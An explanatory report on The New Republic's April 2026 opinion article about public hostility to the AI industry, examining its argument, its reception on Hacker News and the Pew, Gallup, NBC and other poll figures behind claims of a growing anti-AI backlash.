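# The New Republic's April 2026 Article on Public Hostility to the AI Industry

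## What did the article say?

The New Republic, an American magazine of politics and culture, published the opinion article *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* online in late April 2026. The article argues that a populist backlash against AI is growing fast in the United States, that AI companies have fed it by the way they talk and behave, and that violence against them is not a solution. It came out about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass audience, and two weeks after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT.

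### The magazine and the author

Leaders of the American progressive movement founded The New Republic in 1914. It leans left, prints ten issues a year and publishes online every day, mainly for liberal and progressive readers who follow American politics. Those readers were used to criticism of AI. The articles it files under ChatGPT include "Artificial Intelligence Is Dumb" (2023) and "AI Scams Are the Point" (2024).

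The author appears to be Luke Barnes, a senior research scientist at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The podcast episode *AI and the Future of Radicalization feat. Luke Barnes* (Holt and Hayden, 2026) links to the article next to a March piece on chatbots and violence that carries Barnes's byline. Barnes used to cover extremism, online radicalization and disinformation as a reporter and researcher, according to the magazine's profile page, *Luke Barnes*. That may be why an article about public opinion opens with two acts of violence and ends with a warning of more. Barnes also used to work as a threat analyst at Microsoft, according to the Stern Center's profile. Barnes criticizes Microsoft in the article but does not mention the job in the body of the text.

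The article was online by April 25, 2026, when readers discussed it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. An excerpt on bioethics.com is dated April 27, which must be the day that site reposted it.

### The companies, the people and two terms

OpenAI, the company at the center of the article, has an image problem, but its product ChatGPT is very widely used. The market analysis firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as OpenAI's main rival. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was once head of research at OpenAI and wrote in internal messages that the problem with OpenAI was Altman, according to Shopifreaks' *The New Yorker's investigation into Sam Altman* (2026). Barnes mostly treats the two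 men as a pair, although they are competitors and their companies take opposite sides on one of the bills in the article.

A data center is a building full of computers. *Let's debate* (Saul, 2026) says data centers hold servers, storage systems and networking equipment, and points out that such buildings are not new. The ones in dispute here train and run AI models and use a lot of power.

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some who warn of it are outside the industry, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and PauseAI, an organization that wants to halt AI development. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 69* covers how both responded to the attack on Altman's home. Altman and Amodei have given similar warnings while building the technology, and Barnes faults them for this.

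### The argument in order

Barnes begins with the attack on Altman's house on April 10 and with a shooting three days earlier at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a possible data center in his district. Barnes calls both abhorrent but is more interested in the response on social media, especially Instagram, where commenters "seemed to revel in it".

The article then cites poll figures from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, which had just shown that experts were far more hopeful than the public about what AI will do to jobs and the economy. It also cites a Gallup survey showing that Gen Z, the generation now in its teens and twenties, was growing less excited about AI and more angry. Barnes argues that the numbers and the attacks "point in the same direction", toward a fast-growing populist backlash, and the rest of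 the article depends on this claim. To describe the worldview behind the backlash, Barnes quotes the tech journalist Jasmine Sun, who defines AI populism as seeing AI as "an elite political project to be resisted".

Barnes then writes that violence is never an answer and that it does not work politically. Barnes also puts part of the blame on the industry, saying its "tone-deaf" public messaging has contributed to "this reaction". The phrase could refer to the broad backlash or to the attacks, and the difference matters because provoking a firebombing is much more serious than making people dislike a company.

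Barnes criticizes the industry's messaging, saying that executives like Altman and Amodei have for years swung between two bleak stories, one in which AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon and another in which it takes people's jobs or leaves them only gig work. Barnes grants that such talk may go over well at tech conferences and in funding rounds, but argues that it doesn't address ordinary Americans' worries about a shaky job market (especially for new graduates), economic gains that go to the top 0.1 percent, and the rising price of food, housing and gasoline.

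The industry is asking for hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and a huge expansion of data centers. Barnes writes that this expansion has already had significant effects on local electricity bills, but the article's example is a forecast that residential rates in Virginia, the state with the greatest concentration of data centers, could rise by up to 25 percent by 2030.

Barnes allows that people might accept such costs in return for a clear benefit, but argues that there is little evidence of one. A February 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organization that circulates work by economists, found that most companies using AI reported no effect on productivity. A 2025 MIT study found that nearly all corporate AI pilot programs returned nothing. Han-Chung Lee, a machine-learning engineer, argued in a post on the code-sharing site GitHub that even the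 good numbers from inside companies are suspect, because staff produce them to meet adoption targets that nobody can audit. All three sources concern what businesses get out of AI, so they bear on Barnes's complaint that nobody has a clear idea of how AI would improve the workplace, and much less on the complaint that AI offers no public benefit large enough to justify the costs. Barnes concedes that AI may prove immensely valuable and that new technologies usually have a bumpy start.

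Barnes then compares the companies' promises with their conduct. In January, Microsoft promised to subsidize utility rates and limit water use where it builds data centers, but its plan has no independent accountability mechanism. In April, OpenAI published a policy paper whose proposals included a public wealth fund through which all Americans would share in the growth from AI. However, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put millions into a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes state regulation of AI. The company also supports an Illinois bill, Senate Bill 3444, that would shield it from liability for large-scale harms. Anthropic opposes the bill.

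Barnes thinks these cases fit a pattern that the journalist Ronan Farrow had described in The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), in which Altman backs a position in public and then drops it when that would help the company. Shopifreaks reported that the exposé and OpenAI's policy paper came out on the same day.

Barnes ends by asking AI companies for "sustained, verifiable action" instead of more white papers and talk of existential risk. Barnes wants them to be open about what their products can do, accept regulation and responsibility even when it costs them money, and give communities a real say over data centers. Otherwise, Barnes expects AI populism to keep growing and the potential for violence to grow with it.

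### Reported facts and inferences

The facts in the article come from other people's polls, papers and reporting, and Barnes drew the links between those facts. Barnes ran no survey and quotes no interviews.

The article's most important step is to treat two attacks and a set of survey answers as a single movement. A man who fears extinction, a gunman who objects to a local building project and a student who tells Gallup that AI makes them angry may not share much beyond the word "AI". Ordinary political opposition, such as protests, council meetings and votes, would be the best evidence of a movement, but Barnes gives it very little room. The attacks are the only hostile acts that the article describes in any detail, and it mentions canceled or delayed data center projects in one clause, without a number or a place. Better evidence was available, since Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care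 that consumers hate them* (2026) had included a national count of blocked and delayed projects on April 23.

The claim about messaging is also an inference. Barnes places the executives' warnings next to the poll results and concludes that the warnings helped produce the hostility. That may well be true, but Barnes cites no survey asking people why they dislike AI, and no comparison of people who had heard the warnings with people who had not. The closing forecast of more violence has even less support, since two attacks within a week cannot establish a trend.

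Much else in the article is open to checking. These are the main factual claims, roughly in the order in which Barnes makes them:

- Social media users celebrated the two attacks.
- On the long-term effect of AI on jobs, 73 percent of experts are positive and 23 percent of the public; on the economy, 69 percent and 21 percent.
- Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.
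- Among Gen Z, excitement about AI fell from 36 to 22 percent and anger rose from 22 to 31 percent.
- A populist backlash against AI is growing rapidly.
- Violence is not an effective political tactic.
- The executives' talk of extinction and lost jobs helped to turn people against the industry.
- Data centers have had significant effects on the electricity bills of people who live near them.
- 80 percent of companies that actively use AI report no impact on productivity.
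- 95 percent of corporate AI pilot programs brought zero return.
- Public hostility is causing developers to cancel or delay data center projects.
- The AI industry is less popular than Donald Trump or ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency.
- OpenAI and Microsoft have made public promises that their conduct or their lack of outside checks undercuts.

### Reception

Much of this material had already appeared elsewhere that month. Sun's *AI populism's warning shots* opened with the same two attacks and the same contrast between the condemnations and the mood on Instagram; it also mentioned a second attack on Altman's home, which Barnes leaves out. *The AI industry's reputational crisis* (Heath, 2026) discussed the Molotov cocktail alongside the Stanford figures on April 14. *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune newsletter, followed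 two days later. The question of blame had also come up. Altman had asked the public to lower the temperature on AI, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had raised it.

The article drew a large and mostly sympathetic response on Hacker News. Within two hours of posting, it had 164 points and more than fifty comments, according to a copy of the thread on frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum. Many commenters thought the headline was obvious and gave their own reasons, including layoffs, the price of computer memory, misinformation and the use of other people's work to train models. Some described pressure at work to seem more enthusiastic about AI than they were. The commenters were self-selected and had a strong interest in technology, so the thread is weak evidence of public opinion.

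The sharpest objection in the comments concerned the word "discovering". A commenter, SpicyLemonZest, called it a stock phrase and wrote that the article contains no argument that anyone in the industry had failed to expect the hostility. The objection is right about the text, since Barnes never shows an executive being surprised. Heath's reporting also supports it, because founders and executives at major AI labs and big tech companies had been confiding for months that the public hated what they were doing. Another commenter replied that companies about to sell shares to the public presumably do not want people to hate them, and that the industry had decided to market itself through fear, which backfired. On that account, the executives could have known about the hostility for some time and still have misjudged how much it would hurt them.

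One commenter complained instead that the article is really about the attack on Altman's home and uses the public's hatred of AI as a pretext for covering it. The commenter called the headline close to clickbait and wished the suspect had turned to nonviolent activism. Someone replied that nonviolent means do not work, the kind of remark that had worried Barnes on Instagram.

Altman later conceded part of the case, though not in reply to Barnes. In an August 2026 podcast, he said that industry leaders had not done a good job of explaining AI's benefits, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026). He made a blunter admission the same week, which Fortune used as the headline of *'Clearly, people hate data centers'* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Barnes had also complained about poor explanation, but had asked above all for the companies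 to act differently.

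## Where do the article's poll figures come from?

Three organizations collected the poll numbers in the article. Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan research organization, asked American adults and AI experts what AI would do to the country over the next 20 years. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers how teenagers and young adults feel about AI. NBC News (2026) had voters rate a list of politicians, institutions and other names that included AI. Of the figures Barnes quotes, only Gallup's compare two points in time, so only they can show that hostility was growing. None of the figures measures opinion of the AI industry, which is the subject of the headline.

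The table lists the survey behind each figure. A 3-point margin of error means that about 95 in 100 such samples would give a result within 3 points of the whole population's.

| Figure in the article | Respondents | Field dates | Margin of error (points) | Earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% of experts and 23% of the public positive on jobs | Pew: 484 experts, 2,709 adults | Aug–Oct 2024 | About 4 and 2 | None |
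| 69% and 21% positive on the economy | Pew: 529 experts, 2,701 adults | Aug–Oct 2024 | About 4 and 2 | None |
| Nearly two-thirds expect fewer jobs | Pew: 5,410 adults | Aug 12–18, 2024 | 1.6 | None |
| Gen Z: excitement 36% to 22%, anger 22% to 31% | Gallup: 1,572 people aged 14–29 | Feb 24–Mar 4, 2026 | 3.6 | March 2025 |
| Less popular than ICE or Donald Trump | NBC News: 1,000 registered voters | Feb 27–Mar 3, 2026 | 3.1 | None |

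### The gap between experts and the public

Barnes took the expert and public figures from the *AI Index Report 2026*, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) released on April 13, 2026. The report's chapter on public opinion compiles other organizations' surveys and credits these figures to Pew. Pew had published them on April 3, 2025, in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

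The public answered in August 2024 and the experts between August and October of that year. The public's answers predated Trump's second election victory and were 20 months old when the article appeared. Barnes nevertheless writes that the Stanford report "further reinforced" the mood on Instagram after the attacks, and counts its figures toward a "rapidly growing" backlash. Figures from 2024 can't show what happened to public opinion in the spring of 2026. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* made a similar mistake when it described the gap between experts and the public as widening. Showing that would take at least two surveys of experts, and these figures come from one.

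The survey gives a solid picture of the American public in 2024. Pew surveyed members of its American Trends Panel, whom it recruits by choosing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult in the country has a chance of being selected. Pew weighted the answers to match the population by gender, race, education, party and other traits.

The expert sample is much less rigorous. Pew's researchers listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, looked for the email addresses of those living in the United States, and surveyed the 1,013 who replied and confirmed that their work related to AI. Nobody knows the makeup of the AI profession, so Pew could not weight the answers to match it. McClain and colleagues warn that the results represent only the experts who responded. Pew reports a margin of error of 3.1 points for the full expert sample, but that covers only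 chance variation, not any bias from who chose to reply.

The results could depend heavily on which experts replied, because the experts disagreed. Among the men, 63 percent expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive, compared with 36 percent of the women. The experts also included people from outside the industry, since the conferences covered policy, social science and ethics as well as research and business. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

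Pew asked the experts and the public the same questions, and the ones behind these figures were about AI in general, although Barnes contrasts the experts' predictions with "the public's reaction to the industry's designs". Pew also asked a question closer to the article's subject, which Barnes doesn't use: how much confidence the public had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In response, 59 percent answered "not too much" or "none", and 8 percent "a great deal" or "quite a bit". This result would have supported the headline better than anything Barnes quotes from Stanford, though it too dates from 2024 and measures distrust, which is milder than hatred.

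### What Pew asked about jobs

The 73 and 23 percent figures come from a Pew question about the impact AI would have over the next 20 years on "how people do their jobs". That could cover the quality of the work, its speed, or how much drudgery it involves, but not the number of jobs. The body of Stanford's chapter words this correctly, but the list of highlights at the front shortens it to "on jobs alone", and Barnes's "on jobs" has the same flaw.

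Pew asked separately about the number of jobs, and the experts were much more pessimistic on that question. Thirty-nine percent of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 19 percent expected more, and 33 percent expected little difference. Among the public, 64 percent expected fewer, 5 percent more, and 14 percent little difference. The two groups are therefore 25 points apart on job losses, half the 50-point gap that the article implies.

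An expert can expect AI to make office work better and also expect fewer people to be doing it. Some evidently did, because 73 and 39 add up to 112. At least 12 percent or so must have given both answers, assuming that the experts who got the first question were typical of the rest. (Pew put the questions on how people do their jobs and on the economy to different halves of each sample, which is why the numbers of respondents in the table are smaller for those rows.)

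The public's low positive shares also look more hostile than they are if one forgets the other answers on offer:

| Public's view of AI's impact over 20 years | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 27% | 36% | 13% |
| The economy | 21% | 26% | 31% | 22% |

On both questions, pessimists outnumbered optimists but were well short of a majority. On the economy, nearly half of the public either saw equal good and bad or did not know.

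Most of the public gave the pessimistic answer in only one of the three Pew findings, the expectation of fewer jobs. However, people can make this prediction without disliking AI. The experts' answers show this, since 39 percent of them expected fewer jobs but only 15 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The public does seem worried about job losses, as 56 percent told Pew that they were extremely or very concerned about them, compared with 25 percent of the experts.

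Stanford's chapter does include some figures that track change, but they are international and mixed. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025. The share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks had risen from 55 to 59 percent in a year, but the share who said such products made them nervous had also risen slightly, to 52 percent. Barnes leaves these figures out, which is reasonable in an article about Americans.

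### Gen Z's excitement and anger

Gallup's survey is much better evidence for Barnes's claim, because Gallup had asked the same generation about the same statements a year earlier. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the survey was commissioned by the Walton Family Foundation, a charity set up by the family that founded Walmart, and GSV, whose venture capital arm invests in education technology. Neither sponsor has an obvious interest in making young people look hostile to AI.

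Barnes makes a small error in writing that Gallup released the survey in March 2026. Walton Family Foundation (2026) announced the results on April 9, the day before the attack on Altman's home. The interviews ended on March 4, so the attacks and the arguments about them could not have influenced the answers.

The 1,572 respondents were between 14 and 29 years old and answered online. The adults belonged to the Gallup Panel, whose members Gallup recruits at random by address and telephone. Gallup reached most of the teenagers through parents on the panel. Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* describes the earlier survey, which ran from March 6 to 13, 2025, and had 3,465 respondents aged 13 to 28 and a margin of error of 2.4 points. The age range moved up by a year because the generation was a year older.

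Both times, respondents read statements beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me" and said how far they agreed. The 31 percent who "felt angry" in the article are the people who agreed or strongly agreed that AI makes them angry. Barnes reports two of the five feelings:

| AI makes me ... | 2025 | 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Not asked | 49% | 69% | 28% |
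| Anxious | 41% | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The changes in excitement, hope and anger are too large to be sampling noise. The combined margin of error for a change between the two surveys is about 4 points, while excitement changed by 14 points and hope and anger by 9 each. Anxiety did not change. Barnes does not mention the drop in hope, which would strengthen the case, but also does not mention curiosity, the most common feeling. Although anger grew by two-fifths in a year, more than two-thirds of young people still did not say that AI made them angry.

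Most of them still used AI. In 2026, 22 percent used it daily, 29 percent weekly, 11 percent monthly and 20 percent every few months, while 19 percent never used it. The share using it daily or weekly was 51 percent, compared with 47 percent the year before, a difference that Gallup treats as no real change.

AI users and angry respondents overlap less than the totals might suggest. People who never use AI made up about a fifth of the sample, and 59 percent of them were angry, so they account for roughly 11 points of the 31 percent who were angry overall. Over the year, daily users became less excited (down 18 points) and less hopeful (down 11), but no angrier or more anxious. The growth in anger must therefore have come mainly from people who use AI less often or not at all. The figures don't show whether avoiding AI makes people angrier or anger makes them avoid it, but they suggest two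 separate trends, with regular users losing enthusiasm and other young people turning against the technology.

Gallup did not ask respondents why they were angry, but Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that AI may be worsening the prospects of entry-level workers. Among respondents with jobs, the share who thought that the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits rose from 37 to 48 percent, which fits his suggestion well.

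School may be another source of the anger. Eight in ten respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI tools designed to finish tasks faster would make learning harder in the future, and the share who agreed that such tools help them learn faster fell from 53 percent in 2025 to 46 percent. Someone could hold either grievance without seeing AI as an elite political project, so the survey is much better evidence for the rise in anger that Barnes reports than for the label of populism.

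### AI, ICE and Donald Trump

Barnes calls AI "an industry that is less popular than ICE or Donald Trump" and gives no source. The claim almost certainly comes from the NBC News poll, since Fortune (2026) and other outlets had reported the same comparison in March. Hart Research Associates and Public Opinion Strategies interviewed 1,000 registered voters for the poll, mostly by cellphone and partly through an online survey sent by text message.

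Voters in the poll rated their feelings toward "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", on a scale from very positive to very negative. The poll did not cover the AI industry. The difference matters because someone may find a chatbot useful but distrust the company that sells it, or have no view of the company. In the same poll, 56 percent of voters said they had used an AI platform such as ChatGPT in the past two or three months.

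Whether AI is less popular than ICE depends on how one measures popularity. Pollsters often use net favorability, the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative view. Net favorability is −20 for AI (26 minus 46), −18 for ICE (38 minus 56), and −12 for Trump (41 minus 53).

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Very negative | Net favorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 26% | 27% | 46% | 22% | −20 |
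| ICE | 38% | 6% | 56% | 47% | −18 |
| Donald Trump | 41% | 6% | 53% | 47% | −12 |

AI has the lowest net favorability of the three, just behind ICE. Its positive share is 12 points below ICE's and 15 below Trump's, but its negative share is also the lowest. Both shares are low because more than a quarter of voters were neutral about AI, while almost everyone had a positive or negative view of ICE and Trump.

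AI's rank in the full list of 14 names depends on the measure. By share of positive views, it is second from the bottom, above only Iran. By net favorability, it is third from the bottom, because the Democratic Party (−22) scores lower. By share of negative views, it is the eighth most disliked, behind names including Trump, ICE and both political parties.

The two-point gap in net favorability between AI and ICE is also too small to distinguish from sampling error. Net favorability has a wider margin of error than a single percentage because the positive and negative shares can both be off. In a sample of 1,000, the margin is about 5 points for AI and 6 for ICE. The eight-point gap between AI and Trump is borderline. Only the gaps in the positive share are clearly larger than chance would likely produce.

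So "less popular" is fair if it means that fewer people like AI than like ICE. It would be wrong to say that more people hate AI, as Gizmodo does in its headline, *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*. The closest thing to hatred on NBC's scale is a "very negative" rating, and more than twice as many voters gave one to ICE as to AI. Barnes worded the comparison more carefully than Gizmodo did, but the headline of Barnes's article also uses the word "hates".

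The poll doesn't show whether AI's standing was getting worse, because NBC News lists no earlier rating for it. ICE's net favorability fell from −11 in October 2025 to −18 in March 2026, so AI ranked next to ICE partly because ICE had become less popular.

The other AI question in the poll is more useful to Barnes than the ranking because it measures opinion of AI without comparing it to anything else. In response, 57 percent of voters said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, and 34 percent said the opposite. That is a clear majority, although, like the ranking, it is a single measurement.

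### Evidence of a rise

The Gallup survey is therefore the article's only polling evidence of a recent rise in hostility, and it covers only one generation. To show a rise across the whole country, Barnes would have needed a question that pollsters had asked adults of all ages several times.

Pew's polling does not fit a rapid rise in concern about AI in 2026. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent by the following summer. It was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025, the latest reading available when Barnes was writing. It was back at 52 percent when Pew Research Center (2026) asked again in June 2026. By this measure, the big shift in opinion came nearly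 three years before the article.

However, the question may miss some of what Barnes is describing, because it records which feeling is stronger, not how strong it is. A person who was uneasy about AI in 2023 and furious in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Other national figures did change. The share of adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and June 2026. In YouGov polling cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, negative views of AI rose from 34 percent to just over 50 percent in three years.

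## Does the American public hate AI?

Most Americans view AI negatively, but at most about one in five could be said to hate it. Many of the others use AI, see some good in it, and want it to develop more slowly. Opinion has worsened on some measures since 2025, most clearly among young adults, while the national figure on others has hardly changed since 2023.

### How pollsters find respondents

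The most reliable polls use probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random from the whole population. Random selection lets statisticians work out how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. The method is slow and expensive, and many of the people picked refuse to take part. Pollsters can only partly correct for those refusals by weighting the answers.

Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, often for small rewards. A pollster can weight a panel to match the public's mix of ages and education levels, but can't correct for traits that nobody measures, such as how carefully members read the questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an example. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited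 panel, 3 percent did.

The YouGov figures that Axios cited for a rise in negative views of AI come from an opt-in panel, which makes the exact levels less reliable. The upward trend may still be real, since a bias that stays the same from year to year does not distort it.

### Five surveys compared

In November 2026, Max Roser, the founder of the data website Our World in Data, collected recent American surveys about AI and kept only the five with probability samples. Quinnipiac University's interviewers called random telephone numbers. The other four pollsters surveyed online panels they had recruited at random, mostly by mail.

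The results below come from pollsters' reports and news coverage: *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) for Pew, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which covers an Ipsos poll for ABC and The Washington Post.

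| Source | Subject of the question | Adults and dates (2026) | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 3,488, June 22–28 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | More harm or more good | 3,270, May 4–11 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the United States over 10 years | 1,320, June 16–July 19 | 39% | 35% | 18% |
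| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 1,397, March 19–23 | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| ABC News | Good or bad for society | 2,545, October 9–13 | 57% | Not offered | 42% |

In all five surveys, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. This agreement is strong evidence because the pollsters worked separately and asked different questions. The margin varies widely, though. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey and by less than three to two in the Ipsos poll. They made up a majority in three of the surveys and about four in ten answers in the other two.

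### How wording changes the result

Much of the variation probably comes from whether a poll offered a middle answer. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Ipsos offered no such answer, so nearly everyone had to choose between good and bad. The negative share in the Ipsos poll is only 5 points higher than in Pew's, but the positive share is 33 points higher. People with mixed feelings seem to lean positive when they have to choose.

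Word choice may also matter. "Excited" is stronger than "good", and someone who finds a chatbot handy for writing emails may think AI is good without being excited about it. These surveys can't separate the two effects because the questions differed in several ways at once. A proper test would give each version to a random half of the same sample.

Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern in separate questions. Eighty percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent of respondents must have been both. Pew asks people to weigh one feeling against the other, which is partly why only 9 percent of its respondents count as excited.

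The wording matters even more when the subject is human extinction:

- In September, 73 percent of adults told Quinnipiac's interviewers that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival, the figure in the headline of the second Quinnipiac University Poll release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- In October, 33 percent of adults in the Ipsos poll saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.
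- In a poll of registered voters from late May and early June, 27 percent thought extinction because of AI was likely, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports.

Roser takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair, but they may think the risk is small, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

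Opinion also depends on what the AI is for. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas. Optimists outnumbered pessimists only in medical research, by 57 percent to 16. Pessimists led in the other 12, narrowly on the effectiveness of government services (31 to 24) and widely on personal privacy (69 to 6).

Optimism about AI in medical research does not extend to patient care, where few people reject AI outright but most want a human involved. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60 percent of adults are uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent are comfortable. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81 percent still wanted a combination of the two and only 3 percent wanted the AI alone.

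### Changes since 2021

Pew has the longest of these series. The first three columns of figures cover all adults, and the last two show the share of each of two age groups that was more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned, ages 18–29 | Concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
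| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

(In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition first, so comparisons with that year are a little less exact.)

The national level of concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, but only because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026. The older group was much more worried than the younger one in 2023 but less worried by 2026.

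The other pollsters disagree on the overall trend. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4 points, and the share with no opinion fell by 7. So the rise may have come more from undecided people making up their minds than from supporters changing sides.

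Gallup also found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. The share had been 40 percent in 2023, so opinion of AI had improved for two years before worsening again. The increase among adults under 30, from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026, was not a return to an earlier level. It fits both Pew's figures and the growing anger in Gallup's separate survey of Gen Z.

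The Annenberg Public Policy Center is the only one of the five that questioned largely the same people twice in 2026, first in February and March and then in June and July. Barnes's article and the attacks on Sam Altman's home both came between the two surveys. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, but opposition to local data centers rose sharply.

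Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs has grown in every poll series. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent in a year, and in Gallup's, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next decade rose from 73 to 79 percent. Most workers are less worried about their own jobs, though the share of employed people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent.

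Barnes's description of a "rapidly growing" backlash therefore fits young adults well. For the country as a whole, it fits the Quinnipiac figures well, the Gallup figures partly, and the Pew and Annenberg figures hardly at all.

### The shift between the parties

Although the total in Pew's surveys stayed flat, the split between the parties changed. In 2023, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points over the next two years, while the share of Democrats, which had been 31 percent in 2021, rose from 46 to 51 percent. That left the parties about level. By June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to Pew figures published in September and quoted by Roser.

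Other polls show a wider gap. In the Ipsos poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI was bad for society, while 51 percent of Republicans thought it was good. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an opt-in poll from September in which 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

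One possible reason is President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development. Republicans may be following his lead and Democrats reacting against it, though none of these polls tests that explanation. The parties are still much closer on AI than on many other subjects. About half of Republicans share the concern, and only around one in ten people in either party is more excited than concerned.

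### How strong is the dislike?

None of the five questions is about hating AI, so the closest measure is the share of people who chose the most negative answer. In the Ipsos poll, 17 percent said that AI was extremely bad for society and 2 percent that it was extremely good. In the Annenberg survey, 21 percent expected AI to have a very negative impact over the next ten years and 8 percent a very positive one. Both negative shares are close to the 22 percent of voters who told NBC News that their feelings toward AI were very negative.

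About one in five is probably too high an estimate of how many Americans hate AI, because some of these people may judge it harshly without hating it, just as someone can think sugar is terrible for public health without hating sugar. Gallup's question to Gen Z about anger is more direct, but it leaves out everyone over 29.

Still, strong critics outnumber strong supporters by about eight to one in the Ipsos poll. That could matter a lot in politics, because people with strong feelings are usually the ones who attend meetings and call their representatives.

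Americans are more positive about what AI does for them personally. In the same Ipsos poll, 50 percent said it was good for them and 49 percent said it was bad. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Pew found a similar difference, with 40 percent expecting AI to have a negative impact on society but only 31 percent expecting one on themselves.

### Using AI and disliking it

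People who hate a product tend to avoid it if they can, and Americans have been using AI more. The share who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in Pew's 2026 report, with about a quarter using them daily. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72 percent of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who said they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in a year.

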